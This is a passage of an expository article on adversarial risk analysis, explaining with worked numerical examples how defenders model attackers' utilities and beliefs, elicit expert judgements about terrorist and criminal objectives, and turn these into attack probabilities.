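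The table suggests why. Reporting 0.3 instead of 0.2 lowers the overall chance of winning by only 0.01 but raises the chance of winning after an attack from 0.36 to 0.51. Even a small exaggeration can affect a decision. In the marshals example, the department should use marshals if the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31, so an expert who believed 0.2 but reported 0.35 would change the recommendation. An analyst who pays experts this way may do better to tell them that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, without showing them the formula.

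Action distributions create a further problem, because the analyst can score only the forecast for the decision the defender actually makes. Suppose an expert in the routing example believes the probability of an attack is 0.5 without the key and 0.1 with it. An honest expert expects a Brier score of 0.25 if the user goes without the key and 0.09 if the user buys it. Lower scores are better, so the expert would prefer that the user buy the key, and can make this more likely by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.5 for the unprotected route. If the user does buy the key, the analyst cannot score the exaggerated forecast. A flat fee would remove this incentive to exaggerate, along with the reward for careful forecasting.

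## How is the distribution calculated from a model of the opponent?

In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst asks experts what the attacker might want and believe, instead of how likely each attack is, and then calculates what an attacker with those goals and beliefs would do. Other people can inspect and correct each of the experts' judgements, and after a new defence is added, the analyst need only reassess the judgements it affects.

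### Sampling possible attackers

In a sequential problem, an attacker who maximizes expected utility compares its possible actions after seeing the defender's decision *d*, using

$$EU_A(d,a) = \sum_{s} u_A(a,s)\, p_A(s \mid d,a)$$

where $u_A$ is the attacker's utility and $p_A$ is the attacker's own belief about how the attack will end, which may differ from the defender's. A defender who knew both could work out the attacker's best action for every *d* and predict it with certainty.

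In practice the defender knows neither, so the analyst replaces each with a distribution over what it might be, which usually comes from people who have studied the opponent. These distributions are the random utility $U_A$ and the random probability $P_A$. "Random" describes the defender's uncertainty and does not mean that the attacker chooses at random. The action distribution is then

$$p(a \mid d) = \Pr\left[\, a = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{s} U_A(x,s)\, P_A(s \mid d,x) \right]$$

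In words, $p(a \mid d)$ is the defender's probability that *a* is the attacker's best action after seeing *d*. Analysts usually estimate it by simulation:

1. Fix one of the defender's decisions, *d*.
2. Draw a utility function and a set of beliefs for the attacker from the defender's distributions.
3. Calculate the expected utility of every action for an attacker with that utility function and those beliefs, and record the best action.
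4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of draws in which *a* was the best action is the estimate of $p(a \mid d)$.
5. Do the same for the defender's other decisions, then use the results to calculate the defender's own expected utilities.

Each draw describes one possible attacker, whose choice is completely predictable. The spread in the results therefore comes only from uncertainty about which attacker the defender faces.

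Banks and colleagues show that in sequential problems, adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's theory of incomplete information lead the defender to the same decision when each draw is treated as one possible "type" of attacker. They see adversarial risk analysis's contribution as a practical way to specify the types and their probabilities. The two approaches can give different answers in simultaneous problems, where the defender must also model the attacker's guess about *d*.

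### A small example worked exactly

Ríos Insua and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who chooses whether to attack and a defender who chooses whether to defend. An attack either succeeds or fails. The attacker likes a successful attack best and a failed one least, so the analyst can assign them utilities of 1 and 0. Not attacking has a utility *u* between 0 and 1.

If the attacker believes that an attack would succeed with probability $\pi$, the expected utility of attacking is $\pi \times 1 + (1-\pi) \times 0 = \pi$. The attacker therefore attacks if $\pi$ is greater than *u*.

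The defender is uncertain about both numbers. The distribution for *u* is Be(1, 2), which has a mean of 1/3 and makes low values more likely than high ones. The distribution for $\pi$ is uniform from 0.5 to 1 without a defence and from 0.1 to 0.4 with one. Five draws for the case with a defence might look like this:

| Draw | Utility of not attacking | Believed chance of success | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
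| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Attack |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.22 | Do not attack |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Do not attack |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Attack |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | Do not attack |

Two of the five attackers attack, so the estimate is 0.4. This example is simple enough to solve without simulation. The density of Be(1, 2) is $2(1-u)$, so for a given $\pi$ the probability of an attack is

$$\Pr(u < \pi) = \int_0^{\pi} 2(1-u)\,du = 2\pi - \pi^2$$

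Averaging this over the two ranges for $\pi$ gives

$$p(\text{attack} \mid \text{no defence}) = \frac{1}{0.5}\int_{0.5}^{1} (2\pi - \pi^2)\,d\pi = \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92$$

$$p(\text{attack} \mid \text{defence}) = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_{0.1}^{0.4} (2\pi - \pi^2)\,d\pi = 0.43$$

The defence deters some possible attackers but not all. Those with a very low *u* have little to lose, so they attack even when they expect to fail.

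Suppose that the defender loses 100 if an attack succeeds, and puts an attack's chance of success at 0.75 without the defence and 0.25 with it. The expected loss is 0.917 × 75 = 68.75 without the defence and 0.43 × 25 = 10.75 with it, so the defence reduces the expected loss by 58. If the defence made attacks less likely to succeed but no less likely to occur, the reduction would be only about 46, so deterrence accounts for about 12 of the 58.

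Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that calculated probabilities are more precise than direct answers. They report a variance of about 0.00002 for the calculated probabilities and about 0.056 for their benchmark for direct answers, which allows any probabilities as long as the defence does not make an attack more likely. But the smaller figure measures only simulation error. Each of their estimates used 10,000 draws, and a share of 2/3 estimated from 10,000 draws has a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or about 0.00002, however little the expert knows about the attacker. Only experiments can show whether the method improves forecasts.

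### The criminal's side of the routing example

The computer user in the routing example still needs the probabilities of an attack on the cheap route with and without the security key. Ríos Insua and colleagues calculate them by modeling the criminal's decision.

An attack costs the criminal *L* and destroys a fraction $\theta$ of the user's assets. The criminal gains *G* times this fraction, so the profit is $G\theta - L$. The user thinks the criminal is risk-seeking, with a utility of $e^{\lambda y} - 1$ for a profit of *y*. Not attacking has a profit and a utility of zero. The criminal therefore attacks if

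$$E\left[e^{\lambda (G\theta - L)}\right] > 1$$

where the average is over the criminal's own beliefs about $\theta$. The user's uncertainty about the criminal is:

| Input | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack, *L* | uniform, €10,000 to €20,000 | €15,000 |
| Gain if all the assets were destroyed, *G* | uniform, €10,000 to €50,000 | €30,000 |
| Risk coefficient, $\lambda$ | uniform, 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
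| Fraction destroyed without the key | Be(α, β), with α from 5 to 7 and β from 3 to 5 | about 0.6 |
| Fraction destroyed with the key | Be(α, β), with α from 2 to 4 and β from 6 to 8 | about 0.3 |

These ranges come from the article's text. The algorithm printed in the article has different ranges for α and β, such as 0 to 3 instead of 2 to 4 for α with the key. The ranges in the text roughly reproduce the published results, while those in the algorithm would make an attack on the protected route more likely.

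With every input fixed at its mean, the criminal would value the proceeds of an attack on the unprotected route as highly as €19,400 for certain. This is more than the €15,000 cost, so the criminal would attack. With the key, the proceeds would be worth about €10,400, and the criminal would not attack. A user who relied on the means alone would conclude that the key stops all attacks.

The simulation gives a more cautious result. In a million draws by Ríos Insua and colleagues, the criminal attacked in 66% of cases when the user had no key and 23% when the user had one. These probabilities produce the expected utilities given earlier: −89.02 for the safe route, −107.13 for the cheap route without the key and −28.32 for the cheap route with it. The user should therefore buy the key. For the user, this choice is equivalent to a certain loss of about €113,000, compared with €150,000 for the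 safe route. If the key limited the damage but left the probability of an attack at 66%, the equivalent loss would be about €144,000, so most of the key's advantage over the safe route comes from deterrence.

The criminal and the user in this model expect the same average losses from an attack, but the user is much less certain about the outcome and so has far wider distributions. A risk-seeking criminal with those wider distributions would find an attack more attractive because of the chance of a very large gain. The probability of an attack would then rise to about three-quarters without the key and about a half with it. Buying the key would still be the best choice, with an expected utility of about −57.

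### Why uncertainty makes the forecast less extreme

The earlier attacker with a utility of 0.4 for not attacking and a believed 0.6 chance of success will certainly attack if it maximizes expected utility. Suppose the defender is sure of the 0.6 but thinks that the utility of not attacking could be anywhere in a range centred on 0.4:

| Utility of not attacking | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
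| Exactly 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.75 |

The best guess is the same in every row and favours an attack. But a wider range includes more attackers whose utility for not attacking is above 0.6, and they do not attack. For the same reason, if the best guess is that the attacker will not attack, a wide enough range raises the probability of an attack above zero.

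In the small example, if both inputs are fixed at their means, the attacker would certainly attack an undefended target, because 0.75 is more than 1/3, and would never attack a defended one, because 0.25 is less than 1/3. The defence would then seem to save 75, so a defender would buy it for 65. The full distributions give a saving of only 58, so a defender who used them would turn it down at that price.

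*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar effect in an example where an organization chooses among ten levels of protection. Each level costs slightly more than the one below and lowers an attack's chance of success, which is 0.5 at level 0, 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. With the attacker's utilities and beliefs fixed, the model predicts an attack at every level up to 7 and none at levels 8 and 9. The organization should therefore choose level 8, the cheaper of the two that deter the attacker.

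Ekin and colleagues then varied the attacker's appetite for risk and its beliefs about success. Some of the possible attackers would now attack at level 8. The probability of an attack is about 0.4 at level 8 and about 0.04 at level 9, so level 9 becomes the best choice. When they solved the fixed version again with 10,000 slightly different sets of inputs, level 8 was best in only 25% of cases and level 9 in 42%.

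They also made the variances of the attacker's beliefs more than 50 times larger. This spread out the attack probabilities further, but level 9 remained the best choice. A defender can therefore be very unsure what an attacker will do and still have a clear best choice.

Fixed inputs can work well if they happen to be right. *Adversarial classification* compares fixed inputs with uncertain ones in a program that detects altered data. When simulated attackers' beliefs differed substantially from the assumed values, the version that allowed for uncertainty was more robust. This is evidence that the method can tolerate wrong numbers, but the simulated attackers still reasoned as the model assumed.

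The method can also produce false certainty if the ranges are too narrow. In another of Ekin and colleagues' cases, a company buys protection against a competitor who might flood its website with traffic. If the company buys no protection, the model predicts that the competitor will attack for the maximum of 30 days. With 10 gigabits per second of protection, it predicts a mixture of long and short attacks. With 15, it predicts no attack, so the company should buy that amount.

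But every competitor in the simulation has an attack platform that averages between 4 and 7 gigabits per second. If the real competitor could rent a much stronger one, 15 might not be enough, and running more draws from the same ranges would not reveal the problem. An analyst should therefore treat a calculated probability of 0 or 1 as a reason to check the ranges.

### Opponents who do not maximize expected utility

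The calculation also assumes a rule for how the attacker chooses. Rios and Rios Insua defend modeling terrorists as maximizing expected utility by citing research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. This suggests that terrorists respond to incentives, but an attacker could respond to incentives and still often fail to choose the best option.

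The small example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose that the attacker chooses each action with a probability proportional to its expected utility, a rule mentioned earlier. An attacker with a given *u* and $\pi$ then attacks with probability $\pi/(\pi + u)$. Averaging this over the same distributions gives:

| How the attacker chooses | Probability without the defence | Probability with the defence |
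|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| In proportion to expected utility | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Either rule, equally likely | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The defence lowers the probability of an attack by 0.49 if the attacker maximizes and by only 0.23 if it follows the proportional rule. Assuming that the attacker maximizes would therefore more than double the apparent deterrent effect. The proportional rule is also flawed, because its results depend on which outcome the analyst gives a utility of zero. Adding the same constant to all the utilities would change the probabilities but not the attacker's preferences.

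The last row of the table averages the two rules, as the department did earlier when it was unsure whether the terrorists would follow the equilibrium. Banks and colleagues give the example of a defender who assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three ways of reasoning. Averaging also works for different kinds of attacker. In the marshals example, Rios and Rios Insua's 0.75 is a weighted average over two classes of terrorists. The first class has a 0.8 probability of being the threat and would make an attempt with probability 0.84. For the second, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.39.

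Another approach is to assume that the attacker usually picks better options but makes mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares a defence planned for an error-prone attacker with one planned for a perfect maximizer, using eighteen models of how the attacker might behave. The defence planned for an error-prone attacker did better against twelve of the models, including some whose errors followed a different pattern from the one assumed. It did slightly worse against four and about the same against the other two. Among these models, allowing for errors at all mattered more than getting their exact form right.

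### Linked inputs and missing actions

Ríos Insua and colleagues treat the attacker's costs and benefits as independent for simplicity, but warn that more costly attacks probably bring larger benefits. If so, drawing the two separately produces unrealistic attackers, such as one with high costs and small benefits.

For example, suppose an attack costs either 10 or 40 and success is worth either 50 or 200, with each value equally likely. The attacker cares only about average profit, and the defence lowers the attacker's estimate of the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.15.

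| Link between cost and benefit | Probability without the defence | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Higher cost always brings higher benefit | 1 | 0 |

When cost and benefit are linked so that the cost is always a fifth of the benefit, every possible attacker needs a chance of success above 0.2 to attack. The defence lowers the chance below that level for all of them. Assuming that cost and benefit are independent would therefore make the defence seem less effective than it is. With a different link, the same assumption could make it seem more effective than it is, so the analyst should ask experts about costs and benefits together.

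The distribution also depends on the list of actions, because the simulation records only those actions and any other has a probability of zero. The case study in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* includes only one deliberate threat, the hostile competitor, and names several others that it leaves out, including insiders, bombs and the abuse of access privileges.

Leaving out an action also distorts the probabilities of the others. Suppose the attacker in the small example has a second kind of attack, worth as much as the first. Its believed chance of success is a separate draw from the same range of 0.1 to 0.4. With the defence in place, the probability of the original attack falls from 0.43 to about 0.25, because some attackers now prefer the alternative. The probability of an attack of either kind rises to about 0.51, because some who would not have attacked now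 have an option worth taking. An analyst who left out the second attack would overestimate the probability of the first and underestimate the total probability of attack.

### Larger problems

The simulation has to solve the attacker's decision problem for every draw and every defence, which is slow if each side has many options. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) considers two sides that divide their resources among several targets in steps of 10%. An exact solution takes more than a million computations for two targets and about 10 quadrillion for five.

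Approximate methods avoid some of this work. Ekin and colleagues combine the simulation and the search for the best decision in one process, which takes more draws for promising options than for others. In a test game where each side chose a number between 0 and 1, ordinary simulation was faster with steps of 0.1, taking 0.007 seconds against 0.24 for the combined method. With steps of 0.01, ordinary simulation took 13.5 seconds and the combined method took 2.5.

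## How are an absent opponent's objectives and beliefs assessed?

To sample possible attackers, the analyst needs probability distributions for what the attacker wants and believes. Unlike Keshavan Nair, the attacker will not answer questions, so the analyst has to estimate these distributions from the attacker's statements and past behaviour, and from the judgments of people who study it.

### Listing the opponent's objectives

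In *Modeling Values for Anti-Terrorism Analysis*, Keeney (2007) proposed building value models for terrorist organizations. A value model lists an organization's objectives and quantifies how much it cares about each one. Keeney's example was a group that might steal and misuse plutonium. Experts on the organization answer the usual utility questions in its place. Ríos Insua and colleagues point out that the opponent's preferences remain uncertain because the answers come from a surrogate.

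Gregory Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, drew al-Qaeda's objectives from its writings and spoken statements and sorted them into three kinds. Strategic objectives are long-run aims, fundamental objectives are the ends that matter in the decision at hand, and means objectives matter only because they help achieve something else. This sorting helps prevent double counting. If a group wants money only to pay for campaigns, an analyst who gives weight to both the money and the campaigns will count the same benefit twice.

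Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John (2016), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State*, found similar objectives for the group in interviews and presentations by 59 experts as in leaders' speeches and internet sources. This agreement is encouraging, although the experts may have formed their views from the same speeches. They also found many more personal objectives among the group's followers in the internet sources, so an analyst has to consider whose objectives will determine the action.

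Groups that seem similar can have different objectives. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* found that al-Qaeda, ISIL and Hezbollah all wanted to lead the Islamic world and expel Western powers from the Middle East. But ISIL and Hezbollah also had territorial ambitions, while al-Qaeda concentrated on large-scale attacks in the West.

### Why the opponent rarely wants the exact reverse

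Some models avoid assessing the opponent's objectives by assuming a zero-sum conflict, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. John and Rosoff (2014) argue in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* that this is hardly ever a good approximation, and that defenders who assume it often also assume that the attacker shares their beliefs.

In the routing example, assuming that the criminal wants the exact reverse of what the computer user wants can be costly. An attack always leaves the user worse off, so such a criminal would attack the cheap route whether or not the security key was used. Under that assumption, the user should pay €150,000 for the safe route, because the cheap route would be worse, even with the key, if an attack were certain.

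But the criminal in that example has to pay for the attack and gains much less than the user loses. Modeling the criminal this way made buying the key the user's best choice, equivalent to a certain loss of about €113,000. If that model is right, assuming a zero-sum conflict would cost the user the equivalent of €37,000.

An opponent may also have aims that have little to do with the defender. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, draw on research by Max Abrahms to argue that terrorist organizations often try to preserve themselves and the social bonds between their members. Such a group might reject a settlement that offers much of what it publicly demands, because peace would leave it with no reason to exist.

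Leaving out some of an opponent's objectives causes a similar error. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people but caused widespread panic and cost about $1 billion. In a model where the attacker cares only about deaths, such an attack would have a low utility.

### Testing proxy experts

A proxy expert studies an opponent and answers utility questions on its behalf. In John and Rosoff's procedure, the proxy lists the opponent's possible actions and objectives, and a scale for each objective. The analyst then asks about trade-offs and certainty equivalents, as Ralph Keeney did with Nair, except that the proxy says what the opponent would accept. The proxy also scores every action on every objective, as a single number or a range. Rosoff and John use the same approach in *Modeling Adversary Beliefs and Motivations* to build random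 utilities for terrorist leaders.

Researchers can rarely check a proxy's answers against the opponent's own. John and Rosoff did so with two animal-rights groups that use civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant prepared to act as the proxy by reading published material and websites, without contacting the group. The researchers separately questioned one representative of each group.

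| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| What the member supplied | a complete model | only weights and attitudes to risk |
| Options compared | 4 | 7 |
| Correlation between the two sets of utilities | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Proxy's best option | undercover investigations | Antarctic whale campaign |
| Member's best option | demonstrations | Antarctic whale campaign |

In the first case, the proxy listed ten objectives and the member listed six, but the proxy's list covered all the member's concerns. The member ranked undercover investigations a close second. However, the proxy gave high utilities to corporate campaigns and print advertisements, while the member gave them low ones.

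These results are promising but weak. The correlation of 0.81 is based on only the four options that both models included, and two unrelated sets of four utilities would have a correlation at least that high about one time in ten. In the second case, the member used the proxy's objectives and scores, which made agreement more likely. Even so, the member and the proxy agreed little about the six options below the best one.

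The groups were also easier to study than many opponents because they campaign in public and a representative of each was willing to talk. A proxy for a secretive criminal gang would have less material to read, and it would be harder to trust.

### Hidden objectives

The largest disagreement in both cases was about media attention. In the first group, the member gave it 41% of the total weight and the proxy gave it 18%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two models used different scales and the proxy divided the weight among more objectives. But the second member and proxy used the same objectives, and the member still gave media attention far more weight. The second proxy gave the most weight to reducing illegal kills.

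John and Rosoff asked both members whether media attention was just a means to something else, and both insisted it was an end in itself. The researchers suspect political groups avoid advertising this objective, so a proxy who relies on published material will tend to underestimate its importance.

An invented example shows how this could change a forecast. Suppose a group cares only about media attention and reform. On scales from 0 to 1, a publicity stunt scores 1 for attention and 0.4 for reform, while an investigation scores 0.3 and 0.7:

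| Weight on media attention | Utility of the stunt | Utility of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

An analyst would predict an investigation from the proxy's weight and a stunt from the member's. The two options are equally good at a weight of 0.3, so an analyst who considered the range between the two weights would not predict either with confidence.

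The member's answers are not necessarily closer to the truth than the proxy's. Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of their own objectives, so an outsider's longer list may be more complete. A member also speaks from one position in the group, while the proxy's model reflects the group's public statements as a whole. John and Rosoff acknowledge that they cannot tell which model is closer to the centre of the group's values. If they had questioned several members of each group, they could have compared the proxy's errors with the members' disagreements.

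### Constructing random utilities

The analyst next has to express uncertainty about the proxy's answers. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest a Dirichlet distribution for the weights, which extends the beta distribution to several proportions that add up to one. The analyst needs an average for every weight and a variance for just one of them. If that weight has mean *m* and variance *v*, the parameters of the distribution add up to

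$$\frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

and each parameter is this total multiplied by the mean of its weight. For example, suppose an attacker's three objectives have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its variance is 0.01, so the total is 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24 and the parameters are 12, 7.2 and 4.8.

This is convenient, but setting that one variance also fixes the others. Here the second and third weights have standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.08. An analyst who was sure of one weight but very unsure how the remainder was split among the others would need a different distribution.

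The analyst should also avoid making the variance too small. In the first animal-rights group, even a standard deviation of 0.1 around the proxy's 18% would have left only about a 3% chance of a weight as high as the member's 41%.

After drawing the weights, the analyst combines the objectives into a single value and applies a utility curve for the attacker's attitude to risk. The curve's coefficient can be uncertain, like the criminal's in the routing example, which ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggest treating terrorists as risk-seeking when they plan an attack, because anger makes people accept more risk, and perhaps as risk-averse when they carry it out, because fear has the opposite effect. This advice relies mainly on research about people in general.

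Objectives can also change with a group's leadership or in response to the defender's actions. *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* presents a framework for inferring how terrorists' priorities may shift. A defender who keeps using old weights for an opponent's objectives may become more confident in that assessment even though the opponent has changed.

### Inferring weights from rankings

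Experts who know a lot about an opponent may still find it hard to put a number on the weight the opponent gives each objective. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, Wang and Bier (2013) ask experts only to rank targets by how attractive they are to the attacker. The analyst then works out which weights could have produced those rankings.

Asking experts to rank targets directly, rather than to say what attackers value in a target, can prevent some errors. *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* (Wang, 2013) gives an example. An expert might say that attackers care a lot about population density without realizing that Jersey City is denser than New York. A model based on that judgment would make Jersey City a leading target, but an expert who ranked the cities directly would probably not rank it so high.

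To see how the method works, suppose an attacker cares about damage and publicity, and three targets have these scores:

| Target | Damage | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If damage has weight *w*, publicity has weight 1 − *w*. The utilities of A, B and C are then *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.6, so each possible ranking corresponds to a range of weights:

| Ranking, best first | Weight on damage |
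|---|---|
| A, C, B | above 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| B, C, A | below 0.4 |

The analyst begins by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Three experts then give the ranking A, C, B, and a fourth gives C, B, A. The new distribution puts a probability of 0.75 on weights between 0.6 and 1 and 0.25 on weights between 0.4 and 0.5. Assuming one of the targets will be attacked, the probability of attack is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C.

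The analyst can use the same weights to assess a new defence without asking the experts to rank the targets again. Suppose protection lowers A's damage score from 1 to 0.7. An attacker will then prefer A to C only if *w* is above 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The probability of an attack on A falls to 0.27, and that of an attack on C rises to 0.73.

Wang and Bier offer two ways to combine the rankings. One is Bayesian density estimation, which finds a distribution for each expert's complete ranking and averages these distributions. Analysts can also include their own starting distribution and choose how many experts it counts for. If it counts for one expert in this example, the probability of an attack on A before the new protection is 0.68 instead of 0.75.

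Probabilistic inversion uses only the share of experts who ranked each target in each position. It looks for the distribution of weights that reproduces those shares and stays as close as possible to the starting distribution. In the example, it gives the same result as Bayesian density estimation if the analyst's own view is ignored.

The methods can give different results when experts disagree in more complicated ways. In one of Wang's examples, two groups of three experts rank three targets. Each group puts every target first once, second once and third once, but the two groups' complete rankings differ. Probabilistic inversion gives one attribute an average weight of 0.29 for both groups, while Bayesian density estimation gives it 0.25 for one group and 0.32 for the other. The Bayesian method is also better at showing that experts belong to two schools of thought, but Wang warns that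 it may be too sensitive to the views of a few people.

### Allowing for what the experts leave out

Suppose a fifth expert ranks the three targets in the order B, A, C. No weight on damage can produce this ranking, because A and B cannot both have a utility above 0.6. The expert may be considering something other than damage and publicity.

Wang and Bier allow for this by adding an unobserved attribute, on which each target has an unknown score between 0 and 1. The fifth ranking is then possible only if the unobserved attribute has more than 1/11 of the total weight. Wang shows that adding such an attribute, with suitably broad distributions, also gives every target some probability of being attacked, so a surprising attack does not contradict the model.

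A large weight on the unobserved attribute is a sign that the list of objectives is incomplete. Wang and Bier, in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, illustrate this with two hypothetical experts who rank ten American urban areas. The first model includes only expected property losses and population, and the second adds air departures and bridge traffic:

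| | Unobserved weight with two attributes | Unobserved weight with four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 31% | 24% |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 18% |

Transport seems to explain much of the second expert's ranking but little of the first's. But the unobserved attribute gets some weight even when the known attributes explain a ranking perfectly. Wang's simulations suggest that this leftover weight becomes negligible once there are about 15 targets.

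Experts may also disagree about whether an attribute attracts the attacker at all. Some might think a group wants many casualties, while others think it would avoid them for fear of losing support. Wang handles this by allowing negative weights.

Wang also reports an application in which graduate students acted as proxies for terrorists and ranked eight kinds of attack. For one proxy, the utilities derived from rankings and those from direct questions agreed on the three least attractive attacks but differed sharply on two others. Using only the three highest-ranked attacks and the lowest-ranked one gave results close to those from the full ranking. These comparisons are only between methods, so they don't show whether either method matches a real attacker's preferences.

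### Two routes from utilities to probabilities

In *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks*, Levine (2012) calculates the probabilities of different attacks from uncertainty about the attacker's trade-offs, using a formula instead of simulation. In the three-target example, the attacker chooses A when the weight on damage, *w*, is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C otherwise. If all weights are equally likely, the probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.

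*Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (Paté-Cornell and Guikema, 2002) instead uses the proportional rule, which makes each attack's probability proportional to its expected utility. Paté-Cornell and Guikema say that the rule partly reflects the US government's uncertainty about a group's utilities. In their illustration with fictitious numbers, a group's four options have expected utilities of 0.27, 5.6, 8.3 and 12.2, which become probabilities of 0.01, 0.21, 0.31 and 0.47. These expected utilities are lower than the products of the article's own chances of success and utilities, which would give the last option a probability of about 0.40 instead of 0.47.

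The two approaches can rank the same attacks in opposite orders:

| Target | Uncertain trade-offs | Proportional to utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.38 |

C is a good compromise, so it has the highest average utility, but few attackers would rank it first. The proportional rule also assigns positive probability to attacks that nobody with these aims would choose. If the list included ten more targets, each scoring 0.2 on both attributes, the rule would give them a combined probability of 0.56. Treating the trade-offs as uncertain would instead give them zero probability, because C is better on both attributes.

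Paté-Cornell and Guikema multiply these shares by a separate probability that the group will attempt an attack at all, which is 0.4 in the illustration. Halving the expected utility of every attack would not change the shares, so analysts would have to lower this probability themselves to allow for deterrence. An analyst who models uncertain trade-offs can include "no attack" among the options, but needs to know how much the attacker values it.

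### Constructing random probabilities

The attacker's beliefs need distributions too. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that if the attacker has similar information to the defender, the analyst can start from the defender's own estimate and add some uncertainty around it. For a beta distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, the parameters are

$$\alpha = \frac{m}{v}\left[m(1-m)-v\right] \qquad \beta = \frac{1-m}{v}\left[m(1-m)-v\right]$$

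Suppose the defender thinks an attack has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and chooses a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). Then α = 30 × 0.20 = 6 and β = 70 × 0.20 = 14, so the defender models the attacker's estimate of the chance of success with the distribution Be(6, 14).

The earlier attacker, whose utility for not attacking is 0.4, will attack only if it believes its chance of success is above 0.4. The probability that it believes this is 0.16 under Be(6, 14) and 0.21 under a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance, which runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, so the shape of the distribution also matters.

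A very large variance can produce a distribution the analyst did not intend. With a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, the beta parameters are 0.33 and 0.77. Most of the probability is near 0 and 1, which describes an attacker who is nearly certain of either failure or success. An analyst who meant only that the attacker's belief was hard to guess should plot the distribution before using it.

Ríos Insua and colleagues also suggest updating these distributions as attacks succeed or fail. After three successes in four attempts, Be(6, 14) would become Be(9, 15), raising its mean from 0.3 to 0.375. But Be(6, 14) describes the defender's doubt about the attacker's belief, which may differ from the attacker's own doubt. An attacker already sure that the chance of success was 0.3 would barely revise that estimate after four attempts.

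### When the opponent has different information

Brown and Cox point out that an attacker's probabilities may differ from the defender's even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated. A defender with good experts therefore still cannot safely assume that the attacker shares their estimates.

An attacker who has researched its options may know more. In the extreme case, it knows whether the attack will succeed. If the defender's estimate is 0.3, the attacker then has a 0.3 chance of being certain of success and a 0.7 chance of being certain of failure. The average belief is still 0.3, but Be(6, 14) would describe it badly:

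| Utility of not attacking | Attacker's belief follows Be(6, 14): attack | Successful attack | Attacker knows the result: attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The informed attacker is more dangerous in both rows, even though it attacks less often in the first row. In the second row, a defender who wrongly assumed similar information would underestimate the probability of a successful attack by a factor of six.

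If the attacker knows less than the analyst, the analyst should shift the centre of the distribution to match what the attacker knows. Suppose a hidden alarm cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. The alarm does not deter an attacker who is unaware of it, so the analyst should centre the distribution for the attacker's belief on 0.6. With the same variance of 0.01 and a utility of 0.4 for not attacking, the probability of an attack is then about 0.97, compared with 0.16 if the distribution is centred on 0.3.

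Attackers may also misjudge information that they share with the defender. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller found no direct evidence about terrorists' estimates, but they suggest that terrorists probably overestimate their chances, as other people do, and that anger would make them more optimistic and fear more pessimistic. Without direct evidence, an analyst can better justify widening the distribution than moving its centre by any particular amount.

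A defender can also mislead the attacker deliberately, for example by making a weak site look strong, but the analyst must allow for the attacker seeing through the deception. Suppose the defender gives a 0.7 probability that the deception has convinced the attacker that an attack has no chance of success. Otherwise, the attacker's perceived probability of success follows Be(6, 14). If not attacking has a utility of 0.2, the overall probability of an attack is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.25. The analyst should keep the two cases separate, because a single distribution centred on the average belief would describe an attacker who half believes the deception.

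## What if the opponent is predicting the decision-maker?

As in the marshals example, a defender in a simultaneous problem has to judge what the attacker expects the defender to do. That expectation depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects.

### How the regress arises

Suppose a defender can guard one of two sites and an attacker can attack one of them, and neither sees the other's choice. If the attacker attacks site 1 while it is unguarded, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 3. For site 2, the gain and the loss are 2. If the attacked site is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything. Both sides know these values, so each is uncertain only about the other's choice.

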